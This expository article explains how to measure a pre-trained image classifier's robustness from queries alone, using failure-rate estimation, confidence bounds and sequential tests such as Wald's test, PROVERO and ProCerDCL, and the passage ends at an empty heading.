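# Measuring the robustness of a pre-trained classifier by queries alone

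## What does a black-box measurement of robustness measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Its robustness is how little its answers change when its inputs change slightly. Deep neural networks, the usual classifiers for images, can be surprisingly bad at this. In 2013, two research groups independently found effective ways to compute small changes that make a classifier mislabel an input, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Both methods required access to the model's internals.

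Black-box measurement uses only the classifier's answers to queries. The tester makes many randomly altered copies of an input, submits each one and counts how often the answer changes. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued for reporting this kind of number, a probability of failure, whereas classic verification checked only whether a failure was possible.

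### The classifier and what the tester can see of it

CIFAR-10, a public dataset that much of this literature uses, contains small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives a photograph of an airplane as a list of d = 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. It outputs ten scores, one per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. If airplane scores 0.91, bird 0.05 and the other eight classes 0.04 in total, the label is "airplane" and the margin (the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up) is 0.86. "Pre-trained" means that training is over, so the function from the 3,072 numbers to the ten scores stays fixed during testing.

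The network's architecture, weights and activation functions determine that function. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, a simple non-linear rule such as "replace negative numbers by zero". The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the network's output can change per unit of change in the input. The smallest such bound is the supremum of ‖f(x₂) − f(x₁)‖ / ‖x₂ − x₁‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs, and a small value rules out sudden swings in the scores.

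A tester may know none of this. A company that sells classifications over the internet has reasons to keep its model private, so an outside auditor may get an account on the service but no copy of the network. Even a tester who has a copy may be unable to do much with it, since exact verification is NP-hard, as Webb and colleagues point out, and so probably takes time that grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Others ignore the internals on purpose. *gRoMA* (2023), which presents a tool for measuring pre-trained classifiers, makes no assumptions about Lipschitz continuity, activation functions or the network's layout. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz call this the conservative approach. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a measurement that doesn't rely on a Lipschitz constant cannot fail because someone got the constant wrong.

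Black-box access means that the tester can submit inputs and read outputs, but sees nothing else of the model. With label-only access, each query returns just the predicted class; with score access, it also returns a confidence score for every class. (NIST divides attackers the same way, into "decision-based" and "score-based".) Suppose the tester submits three noisy copies of the airplane image, and the scores for airplane and bird are 0.88 and 0.07, then 0.62 and 0.30, then 0.41 and 0.47. A tester with label-only access sees "airplane, airplane, bird". A tester with score access can compute margins of 0.81, 0.32 and −0.06, and so learns that the second copy was already part of the way to a failure. The runner-up score, here and later, is the highest score for any class other than the one predicted for the *unperturbed* image, so in the third copy it is bird's 0.47, even though bird has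 overtaken airplane.

Gradients give more information than scores alone. A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each of the 3,072 input numbers changes, which points to the quickest way of shrinking the margin. Someone with access only to scores can approximate the gradient by nudging the input numbers one at a time, but this takes 3,072 queries on top of the first. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient directly, and can also attempt white-box verification, proving a property of the network from its weights and structure. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box access, such as a known architecture with unknown weights.

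### Small changes and how to count the failures

The perturbation set defines what counts as "a little". It contains all the altered versions of an input that the tester wants to consider, often those within some distance ε of the original. Three distances are common. L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the size of the largest change. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), a predecessor of gRoMA, used L∞ with ε = 0.04 on CIFAR-10 images, so every colour value could change by up to 0.04, or about ten steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

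The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Shifting all 3,072 values of the airplane photograph by 0.04 gives an L∞ distance of 0.04, an L2 distance of about 2.2 and an L1 distance of about 123. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in all three distances. A limit of 0.04 in L∞ therefore allows the first change and excludes the second, while a limit of 1 in L2 does the reverse. The set doesn't have to be a ball around the image, and some researchers use rotations or translations.

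An adversarial example is a member of the perturbation set that the classifier labels differently from the original input. The classifier has worst-case robustness at an input x if the set contains no adversarial example, that is, if label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ in the set.

"Different" here means different from the classifier's own label for the original image. Some papers, including *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), compare with the true label instead. The two conventions differ only when the classifier gets the original image wrong. The first can make a poor classifier look good. A program that labels every image "airplane" is perfectly robust by that standard, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure.

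The second way to count failures requires one more ingredient, a perturbation distribution, which is the probability law from which the tester draws random perturbations. The random failure rate p is the probability that such a draw changes the label:

p = Pr[ label(x′) ≠ label(x) ], with x′ drawn from the perturbation distribution.

Apart from how exact ties are counted, p is also the probability that the margin drops below zero. Some papers report 1 − p as "probabilistic robustness". Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call p the adversarial density, because under uniform noise it is the fraction of the perturbation set that is adversarial.

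The distribution is easy to overlook and can change the answer a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, measured an ordinary ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 under three kinds of noise. Converted into random failure rates, and averaged over the test images that the network labels correctly when they are clean, their results are these:

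| Noise | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.4% | 23.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Gaussian | 3.8% | 38.1% | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Laplace | 4.0% | 39.0% | 56.8% | 70.2% |

Failure rates also vary between images, which the averages don't show. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, about 90% of the images had a failure rate of at most 1%, but about 5% had a failure rate above 10%. So p depends on the classifier, the image and the noise distribution, and a figure quoted without the last two is nearly meaningless.

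### One classifier can win on one count and lose on the other

A two-dimensional drawing shows how the two counts differ. A point represents the original image, as if images had two numbers instead of 3,072, and the disc of radius 1 around it represents the perturbation set. Classifier A mislabels only a wedge, four degrees wide, that runs from distance 0.1 to the edge of the disc. Classifier B mislabels only the ring beyond distance 0.6, but it mislabels all of it. The nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so an opponent has to change the input six times as much to fool B. If points are scattered evenly over the disc, however, about 1.1% fall in A's wedge and 64% in B's ring.

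Baluta and colleagues draw a pair like this to argue that distance to the nearest failure is not the only quantity worth knowing. Their argument is strongest for systems that take a vote over many noisy copies of an input. Such a system would classify this input correctly if it used A and incorrectly if it used B, wherever the nearest adversarial example lies.

The ranking of real networks can reverse in the same way, though less dramatically. The PRBench results include two ResNet-18 models trained to resist perturbations, one by a method called ALP and one by a method called AT-PR. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of deliberate attacks, ALP keeps 48.4% of test images correct and AT-PR 44.0%. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, AT-PR does better, with an average failure rate of 0.32% compared with 0.73% for ALP. The attack figures count all test images, while the noise figures count only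 those the model labels correctly without noise. If the attack figures are also restricted to images the model labels correctly when unperturbed, ALP's lead under attack grows, with about 65% still correct compared with about 51% for AT-PR.

### Two questions

A tester can therefore ask whether any image in the perturbation set changes the airplane photograph's label, and how often a random perturbation changes it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats the first question as a concern of security and the second as a concern of reliability in ordinary use. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar split in the research it reviews, between robustness to deliberate attack and robustness to accidental corruption of the data.

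Which question matters depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker looks for the weakest point, however rare it is. Accidental perturbations, such as those from a scratched camera lens or a faulty data link, are not chosen to cause errors, and Levy and Katz argue that they are the more realistic worry for, say, aircraft systems in wide service. They point to jet engines, which sometimes fail. Manufacturers measure how often, and regulators use that rate to judge the safety of the aircraft. The analogy is incomplete because aviation rules limit failures per hour of operation (one in a billion hours for the "extremely improbable" kind), whereas p is a rate per perturbed input. Converting p to an hourly rate requires an estimate of how often perturbations of that kind occur in service, which querying the classifier cannot provide.

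The tester can answer the second question directly by sampling. The tester draws n perturbations independently, submits the n altered images and divides the number of failures by n. If 3 of 1,000 noisy airplanes are classified as something else, the estimate of p is 0.3%. Statistical bounds on the error of this estimate involve n but not the network's internals. Often the tester only needs to know whether p is below some limit θ. A draft international standard on statistical methods from ISO (2025) describes this kind of test and requires the limit to be fixed before the assessment starts. A report that p is below θ, together with the test conditions and the allowed probability α that the report is wrong, is a certificate. White-box methods also produce certificates, some of them with α = 0.

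A single failure in the same sample settles the first question, because the failing image is itself an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a sample without failures leaves the question open. Fifty random points on the sheet of paper miss classifier A's wedge completely more than half the time. If the scores vary continuously with the input, any clear-cut failure has a patch of failing neighbours, so uniform noise has some chance of landing there, but in 3,072 dimensions the patch can be far too small for any practical sample to hit. The ISO draft therefore describes these statistical approaches as "not sound", in contrast to formal verification, which can be sound.

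Testers hope to gain mostly generality from black-box access. The method needs only the ability to run the classifier, so it applies to any architecture, and Webb and colleagues stress that theirs requires neither Lipschitz continuity nor any specific form of network. The classifier's size matters only because it affects how long each query takes. Levy and colleagues measured the robustness of a network of about 800,000 parameters around one hundred images per class, in under 21 minutes for each class on a rented cloud machine. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) later applied the approach to large language models, also without access to the parameters. According to Baluta and colleagues, the approach also works for classifiers that use randomness to produce their answers, as long as one query does not affect the next. The test is also easy to repeat. The ISO draft recommends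 a fresh statistical assessment when a network moves to hardware with different arithmetic or to a different software stack, and requires one for networks that continue to learn in service. A black-box tester can do this by rerunning the same script on the new version.

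## Why do random queries say anything about an unknown network?

Ten thousand random queries determine the random failure rate p to within about one percentage point for any classifier, and much more closely if failures are rare. Yet 10,000 noisy copies of the airplane photograph are a tiny fraction of the perturbation set. If each of the 3,072 colour values could take only two levels, there would already be 2^3,072 different images, a number with 925 digits. So few queries are enough because the tester is estimating a single number, not mapping where the failures lie.

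### A coin with an unknown bias

The argument starts by fixing the classifier, the input and the perturbation distribution. The tester then draws a perturbation, submits the altered image and writes down 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Before each draw, the probability of a 1 is p, because that is how p is defined. If the draws are independent, the resulting list of zeros and ones follows the same probability law as n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The number of failures X therefore has a binomial distribution:

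Pr[ X = k ] = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n queries.

This formula depends on the network only through p. The network's weights, layers and activation functions determine which images fail, and so how large p is, but two networks with the same p produce statistically indistinguishable lists of zeros and ones. The formula does not depend on the input dimension d either, because every query reduces 3,072 numbers to one. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they use similar sample sizes for small and large countries. The scores do not have to vary smoothly, since the failures would still behave like coin tosses even if the scores jumped wildly between neighbouring images.

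Baluta and colleagues build their verification tool on this argument, and the underlying bounds require only that the samples be independent. For a classifier that is itself random, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) treats a random draw of the network's weights and noise together as one sample, so the estimated probability covers both sources of chance.

Zhao describes probabilistic robustness as a limiting relative frequency, the share of labels that stay unchanged in an endless series of independent perturbations. A real test stops after n queries and yields the share of failures p̂ = X/n. The remaining question is how far p̂ can be from p.

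### How far off the count can be

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a simple answer:

Pr[ |p̂ − p| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed error probability α and solving for t gives a margin of √( ln(2/α) / 2n ). Suppose 12 of 10,000 noisy airplanes change label, so p̂ is 0.12%. With α = 5%, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 1.36 percentage points. Since p can't be negative, the tester learns that p lies between 0 and 1.48%. This range is correct but not much help, because the margin is eleven times the estimate.

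The margin is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including one half, where the count varies most. The standard deviation of p̂ is √( p(1 − p)/n ), which for 10,000 queries is 0.5 percentage points at p = 50% but only 0.035 points at p = 0.12%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, is narrower when p is small because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the value of p at which 12 or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and its lower end is the value at which 12 or more would. For the airplane test, the interval is about 0.06% to 0.21%. A tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 2.3 million queries to get a margin as small as the 0.09 points between the estimate and that upper end.

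Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because the tester can calculate the margin before submitting any queries. It also works for averages of quantities other than zeros and ones, such as the airplane score, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

If there are no failures, the calculation fits on one line. A classifier with failure rate p gets through n independent queries without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Values of p that make this probability smaller than α are too large to be credible, which leaves

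p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n.

Ten thousand queries without a failure therefore bound p by about 0.046% at 99% confidence. At 95% the numerator is close to 3, which is why medical statisticians call this the "rule of three". Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more queries, but tightening the limit on p can take far more. At 99% confidence, showing that p is below 1% takes about 460 queries without a failure, 0.1% takes about 4,600, and one in a billion, the figure aviation rules use per hour of flight, would take 4.6 billion.

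Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the same formula sets a minimum for the limit. With 100 queries and α = 0.1%, the limit can't be below 6.7%, even if the classifier never fails. Clopper–Pearson intervals are also slightly wider than necessary. A test with n queries has only n + 1 possible results, and therefore n + 1 possible intervals, so the true error probability is usually below α. Voráček removes the extra width by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring intervals, and proves that no valid interval can do better. For a clean test the limit becomes 1 − (α/W)^(1/n), which with W = 0.5 is 0.039% instead of 0.046%. An auditor would probably not use this improvement, because two testers who got identical answers from the classifier would publish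 different limits, and whenever W is below α, the formula rules out every p, including zero.

"99% confidence" means that if many testers followed this procedure, at most 1% of them would announce a false limit. It doesn't mean there is a 99% probability that p is below 0.046% in this particular case, which would require some prior view of how likely different values of p were.

### What the tester has to get right

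All of these formulas require the tester to draw each query independently of the others. The noise on different pixels within a query can be correlated. For example, a random fog that brightens the whole picture at once is a valid perturbation, as long as the tester draws a new fog for each query.

Independence can fail because of simple mistakes. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed produces the same numbers. If a tester splits 10,000 queries among ten machines and forgets to give them different seeds, each machine submits the same 1,000 images. A run without failures then supports a limit of about 0.46%, ten times the limit the tester will report.

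Someone can also tamper with the random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method that classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies and certifies the result with a Clopper–Pearson bound. They changed one bit in every 64 produced by the default generator of NumPy, a popular Python library. This change could overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests that NIST recommends. Such an attack requires access to the tester's software, so it is less likely than a repeated seed, but it is a good reason for testers to keep the noise they used so that others can check it.

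The classifier must also stay the same throughout the test, and its answer to one query must not depend on earlier ones. Online services can violate both conditions without telling anyone. Suppose a company replaces its model after 9,000 of the 10,000 queries. The old model never fails, and the new one has a failure rate of 0.1%. The new model has a 37% chance of getting through the last 1,000 queries without a failure, in which case the tester will certify it at less than half its true failure rate. A service that recognises near-duplicates and returns a stored answer can distort the result even more, because the 10,000 queries then provide no more information than one.

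The tester has to choose the perturbation distribution before seeing the results. A classifier whose failure rate is 0.046% under each of twenty kinds of noise has a 1% chance of a clean run of 10,000 queries under any given one. If the tester tries all twenty with separate draws, the chance of at least one clean run is 18%. Publishing only that run would be misleading, as would trying many photographs and reporting only the best result. A tester who wants twenty results can divide α by twenty, which guarantees that all the limits hold simultaneously with the original confidence. For clean runs of 10,000, this raises the limit only from 0.046% to 0.076%. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing* likewise gives each of its many bounds an equal share of the error probability.

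Finally, the tester may not stop just because the results look good. A tester who keeps going until 1,000 queries in a row produce no failure will always succeed eventually. If the true failure rate p is 0.5%, this takes about 30,000 queries on average, and the classifier fails on about 150 of them. A tester who reported only the last 1,000 would wrongly conclude that p is below 0.46%. The rule also causes problems for honest testers, as Voráček explains. If a tester plans 100,000 queries and it is obvious after ten that the input will not pass, the other 99,990 are wasted. The full 100,000 may also turn out to be slightly too few, and the tester cannot simply add more because α is already used up. Sequential tests avoid both problems because they allow for repeated looks from the start.

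### The result depends on the noise

Even a correctly run test measures the failure rate for only one perturbation distribution. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that reached 92.9% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 89.4% under uniform noise of up to about 8/255 per colour value, and to 57.6% under noise about three times as large. They advise choosing a distribution that reflects the perturbations the classifier should withstand, without trying to model real disturbances exactly. Most importantly, the distribution should give some probability to every perturbation of concern.

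In high dimensions, uniform noise within L2 distance ε hardly tests small perturbations. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so a uniform draw lands within a fraction r of the full radius with probability r^d. In two dimensions, a quarter of the points lie within half the radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the probability of landing within 99% of the radius is about 4 in 100 trillion. In a test with 10,000 queries, the smallest perturbation typically has 99.7% of the maximum size.

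A test like this measures failures at distance ε and gives almost no information about shorter distances. In principle, a classifier could mislabel every image between 10% and 90% of the radius and still have a failure rate of around 10^−141. The practical danger is smaller because real classifiers tend to fail more often as noise grows, as the PRBench figures showed, though the coin-toss argument doesn't guarantee this. To cover shorter distances, the tester can draw the size of the perturbation uniformly between 0 and ε and then draw a random direction, or run separate tests at several sizes and divide α among them.

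Uniform noise in L∞ has a similar peculiarity. Each of the 3,072 colour values changes by an independent amount between −ε and ε, and the sum of the squared changes hardly varies from draw to draw. With ε = 0.04, the L2 length of the noise is almost always close to 1.28, although the perturbation set contains changes of every length from 0 to 2.2.

### When nobody knows the distribution

Someone testing a roadside camera may know roughly how large the disturbances can get and very little else about them. For this situation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose considering a whole set Ω of possible distributions and reporting the result for the worst of them. Stated as a failure rate, their quantity is

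p_worst = sup Pr[ label(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from ω, over all distributions ω in Ω,

where y is the true label and every distribution in Ω stays inside the perturbation set. The failure rate under any one member of Ω can't exceed p_worst. If Ω contains every distribution, it includes those that put all their probability on a single perturbation, and p_worst is then 1 as soon as one perturbation in the set causes an error. So depending on Ω, the quantity can be an ordinary random failure rate, a test of worst-case robustness or anything in between. The tester no longer has to pick a distribution, but does have to pick Ω.

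Nobody can search through all distributions, so the method searches among Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped distributions. A small neural network sets the weight, centre and shape of each one, in some versions differently for each image or class. The method draws noise from the mixture at low resolution, enlarges it to the size of the image and squashes it into the allowed range. Over 50 passes through the training images, it adjusts the mixture to make the classifier's margin as small as it can. It then freezes the mixture and counts failures on test images with fresh noise. Because the mixture no longer changes, these tests can be treated as a series of coin tosses.

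On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, a ResNet-18 failed on 2.8% of uniform perturbations, 4.7% of Gaussian ones and 23.7% of those from a learned mixture of seven clouds. AutoAttack fooled it on every image. (All four figures leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise.)

The learned mixture is clearly a harsher test than the usual noise, but the paper overstates its result by calling it "conservative". A search can miss the worst distribution, so it gives a lower bound on p_worst, whereas a safety certificate needs an upper bound. The paper's own experiments suggest that the estimate is far below p_worst. Letting the noise depend on the image enlarges Ω, so it cannot lower p_worst, yet with seven clouds the estimate fell from 26.8% to 15.8%. A version in which the noise depended on the class, without the enlarging step, reached 63.1%. Wang and colleagues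 found that motion blur at its mildest setting, which need not respect the limit of 16/255, reduced the network's accuracy to 73.7% of its clean value, a slightly larger loss than the learned noise caused.

The method also needs more than black-box access, because fitting the mixture requires gradients through the classifier. For the ResNet-18, fitting took a little over a minute per pass, or about an hour in total on one graphics card. Counting failures afterwards took four seconds.

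### Recording errors instead of label changes

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also uses black-box access and Gaussian noise, but records an error instead of label changes. For classifiers, computing this error requires the scores and the true labels. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. This version of the Brier score is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a completely confident wrong one. The clean airplane, with a score of 0.91, has an error of about 0.005. The noisy copy on which airplane dropped to 0.62 and bird rose to 0.30 has an error of about 0.12, more than twenty times as much, although a tester counting label changes would record a 0 for it.

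The measure averages this error over a test set and reports the smallest bound b that the average stays within, under fresh noise, with probability at least 1 − α:

b(σ) = the smallest b such that Pr[ average error ≤ b ] ≥ 1 − α,

where σ is the strength of the noise. Levene and Harris set α to 5% and approximate b by sampling. Coin tosses help here too, since each noisy pass through the test set either exceeds a given bound or doesn't. The chance that 59 independent passes all stay below the true b is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the largest average error among them is a safe estimate of b at 95% confidence. For their test set of 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, this would mean 59,000 queries.

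They repeat the measurement for σ from 0 to 1, in units of each input feature's own standard deviation, and plot the bound b as a multiple of the noise-free error. For the MNIST network, the bound reaches twice the noise-free error at σ of about 0.15 with noise on every pixel, and at 0.46 with noise on a random quarter of the pixels. This plot is more useful than a single figure to someone who doesn't know how strong the noise will be. But an average over the test set can hide an image that the network misclassifies nearly every time, and dividing by the noise-free error favours models for which that error is already high. The bound for a network that diagnoses heart disease stays below twice its noise-free error up to σ = 1, but that error is nearly eight times the MNIST network's.

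Levene and Harris also fit an S-shaped curve to each plot and rank their five data sets by the shape of the curves, ignoring their height. The ranking is hard to take seriously as a measure of robustness, because the top-ranked model, which predicts US cancer death rates from the calendar year, has an error bound that doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower σ than for any of the other four.

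## How can a failure-rate limit be tested with fewer queries?

Deciding whether p is below a limit θ can take far fewer queries than measuring p. Suppose the limit is 10%, and 30 of the first 100 noisy airplanes change label. If p were 10%, a result this bad would occur about once in 40 million attempts, so the tester can stop and reject the classifier without knowing whether p is 25% or 35%. The decision takes more queries the closer p is to the limit, and if p is almost exactly θ, no practical number of queries is enough. Tests therefore include a tolerance η and only need to distinguish p ≤ θ from p > θ + η.

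Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 10%, η = 0.1 percentage points and an allowed error probability α of 1%. By their formula, estimating p closely enough to compare it with θ takes over 55 million queries, whatever p is. Their adaptive test needs 4,246 queries if p is 30%.

### Wald's running score

The sequential probability ratio test stops sampling as soon as the evidence suffices. Abraham Wald published it in 1945 for quality control in factories. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes it as the traditional choice in statistical model checking, a field that tests systems with random behaviour by running them many times.

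The tester keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each query adds one of two amounts:

- after a failure, ln( (θ + η)/θ ), which is positive;
- after an unchanged label, ln( (1 − θ − η)/(1 − θ) ), which is negative.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the results so far if p were θ + η and their probability if p were θ. The tester rejects the classifier when the score reaches ln( (1 − α)/α ) and accepts it when the score falls to minus that value. In the example, a failure adds 0.00995 to the score, an unchanged label subtracts 0.00111, and the test stops at plus or minus 4.6. If p is 30%, the score rises by 0.0022 per query on average and reaches the upper boundary after about 2,080 queries.

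These boundaries are approximations. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) notes that the probability of one kind of error can slightly exceed its allowance, though the sum of the two probabilities never exceeds the sum of the two allowances. It also cites a simulation with allowances of 20% and 10%, where the observed error rates were 17.5% and 8.2%.

### PROVERO tries the cheap tests first

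PROVERO, a tool Baluta and colleagues first posted in 2020, uses a different method to reach an early decision. It is built from a fixed-size test with two thresholds, θ₁ and a larger θ₂. The test submits n queries and returns "yes" if the share of failures is at or below a cut-off t between the thresholds, and "no" otherwise.

The sample size follows from two inequalities known as Chernoff bounds. If p = θ₁, the share of failures exceeds θ₁ + a with probability at most exp(−na²/3θ₁). If p = θ₂, it falls below θ₂ − b with probability at most exp(−nb²/2θ₂). The cut-off has to serve both cases, so a + b must equal the gap θ₂ − θ₁. Setting both probabilities to α and solving for n gives

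n = ( √(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂) )² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/α).

The test needs more queries when the thresholds are close because the squared gap between them is in the denominator. It takes 4.6 million queries when applied directly to thresholds of 10% and 10.1%, but only 93 when applied to 0 and 10%.

PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps between thresholds and narrows them, alternating between two kinds of interval. A proving interval has θ as its upper threshold, so a "yes" means that p is at most θ, and the run ends with "yes". A refuting interval has θ + η as its lower threshold, so a "no" means that p is above θ + η, and the run ends with "no". Any other result is inconclusive, so PROVERO halves the interval and tries again with fresh queries. Once both kinds of interval have shrunk to width η, it runs one last test on θ and θ + η and returns the answer.

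Each of these tests could go wrong, so PROVERO divides α among them. It counts 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η) tests, which is about 19.5 in the example, and gives each an equal share of about 0.05%. The first four tests then look like this:

| Test | Thresholds | Queries | Result that ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | 0 and 10% | 152 | no failures |
| Refuting | 10.1% and 100% | 37 | at least 14 failures |
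| Proving | 5% and 10% | 2,110 | at most 154 failures |
| Refuting | 10.1% and 55.05% | 96 | at least 25 failures |

When p is 30%, about one run in five ends at the second test. Most of the others end at the fourth, after 2,395 queries in total. Baluta and colleagues give a higher figure, 4,246, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

The next table compares the two methods on the same example. Wald's figures are averages, and PROVERO's are the most likely totals according to its published formulas.

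| True p | Wald's test | PROVERO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,134 | 152 |
| 10% | 815,000 | 14.9 million |
| 10.05% | 1.9 million | 14.9 million |
| 30% | 2,080 | 2,395 |

PROVERO needs very few queries for a classifier that never fails, because its first proving interval is so wide. When the failure rate is near the limit, it runs all seventeen preliminary tests without a result and then runs the final test with a small share of α. It therefore uses more than three times the 4.6 million queries that the final test alone would have taken with the full α.

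### The experiments, and what the savings are relative to

Baluta and colleagues tried PROVERO on 38 networks, 33 for MNIST digits and five large ones for ImageNet photographs. They checked nearly 37,000 combinations of network, image and perturbation size, and compared the results with those of deliberate attacks and a white-box verifier called ERAN. Fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases were inconclusive. It is unclear how any case could be inconclusive, since the published test uses a single cut-off for "yes" and "no".

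On MNIST, PROVERO used 27 times fewer queries than plain estimation with θ = η = 1%, and 687 times fewer with θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%. These factors are accurate, but they are large partly because the estimation formula ignores θ and gives a higher query count than estimation needs. In the example above, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 10.6 million queries, rather than 55 million, would be enough to estimate p to within half the tolerance.

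It is fairer to compare PROVERO with its own two-threshold test, run once on θ and θ + η. In the setting with the 687-fold saving, this single test takes 18,996 queries. The median PROVERO run took 83,121, the number the formulas give for a run that goes through every interval. So in the typical case, the adaptive part more than quadrupled the number of queries.

This happened because θ was no larger than η in all of these experiments, which makes even the first proving interval too narrow for PROVERO to use. PROVERO can then answer "yes" only at the last test, after about ten refuting tests that a robust classifier has almost no chance of ending early. The adaptive design saves queries on classifiers that fail often, but most of the MNIST cases evidently did not involve such classifiers.

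Baluta and colleagues report averages of about 660,000 queries per image for three of the ImageNet networks, with θ = η = 0.1%. At their speed of 0.003 seconds per query, that takes roughly 33 minutes. Their formulas limit a single check to about 177,500 queries, so the averages probably include the checks at all four perturbation sizes.

### What a "yes" is worth

PROVERO is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to return "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer counts as correct.

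A "yes" therefore supports only the claim that p is at most θ + η. With θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, that is 0.11%, eleven times the limit being tested. A plain run of 4,185 queries without a failure supports the same claim at 99% confidence, and a failure-free run as long as the median PROVERO run, 83,121 queries, would lower the bound to about 0.0055%. The tolerance η should be small compared with the limit θ, but reducing it takes many more queries because it appears squared in the denominator of the sample size.

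The first half of the guarantee also fails for some small limits. The Chernoff bound for an excess of failures holds only if a is no larger than θ₁, and wide refuting intervals violate this condition. With θ = η = 0.1% and α = 1%, the first refuting test uses 17 queries, and a single failure is enough for a "no". A classifier with p = 0.1% should get a "yes" at least 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure in 17 queries is 1.7%. This mistake makes PROVERO too strict, which is safer than being too lenient, and its "yes" answers rely on the other bound, which holds.

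### One test instead of a family of intervals

In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the intervals and go back to a single sequential test. They built it mainly to check whether a compiler, which translates a trained network into faster code for a particular chip, changes the network's answers, but it works just as well for random failure rates.

After each query, ProCerDCL computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for p. It answers "yes" as soon as the upper bound is at or below θ and "no" as soon as the lower bound is above θ + η. If neither has happened by a fixed maximum number of queries, it returns no verdict. The maximum is PROVERO's sample size for θ and θ + η, which is 22,105 queries with the default settings of θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and α = 1%. A "yes" means p ≤ θ, and each kind of wrong verdict has probability at most α. If p is between θ and θ + η, PROVERO may answer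 either way, but for ProCerDCL both answers count as errors and the right result is no verdict.

Ordinary 99% intervals would not stay valid over so many looks at the results, so Li and colleagues offer two corrections. The first divides α equally among the looks and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval at each one. With this correction, even a perfect classifier needs 1,523 queries to pass, compared with 459 in a test with a fixed number of queries. Looking only after every hundredth query would reduce the 1,523 to 1,100.

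The second correction is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that *all* contain p with probability at least 1 − α, however long the series runs. ProCerDCL's version averages the probability of the observed results over all possible failure rates, with fixed weights. It then rules out any p under which the results are less than α times as probable as this average. For the test with 12 failures in 10,000 queries and α = 5%, this gives an interval of about 0.03% to 0.31%, compared with 0.06% to 0.21% for a single Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval is wider because it allows the tester to stop at any time for any reason. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stopping rule of this type to decide whether a language model's rate of fabricated answers to a prompt is acceptable.

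Like any count of failures, the test needs independent draws and labels that depend only on the input. Li and colleagues checked the second requirement on about 100,000 perturbed inputs and found that repeating a batch, reordering it or replacing half of it never changed a label. But submitting images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 labels on one network and 1 of 25,600 on another, because the compiled program runs different code for different batch sizes. Effects this small matter only when θ is close to 0.01%, but they mean that a certificate applies only to the batch size used in the test.

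### How much ProCerDCL saves

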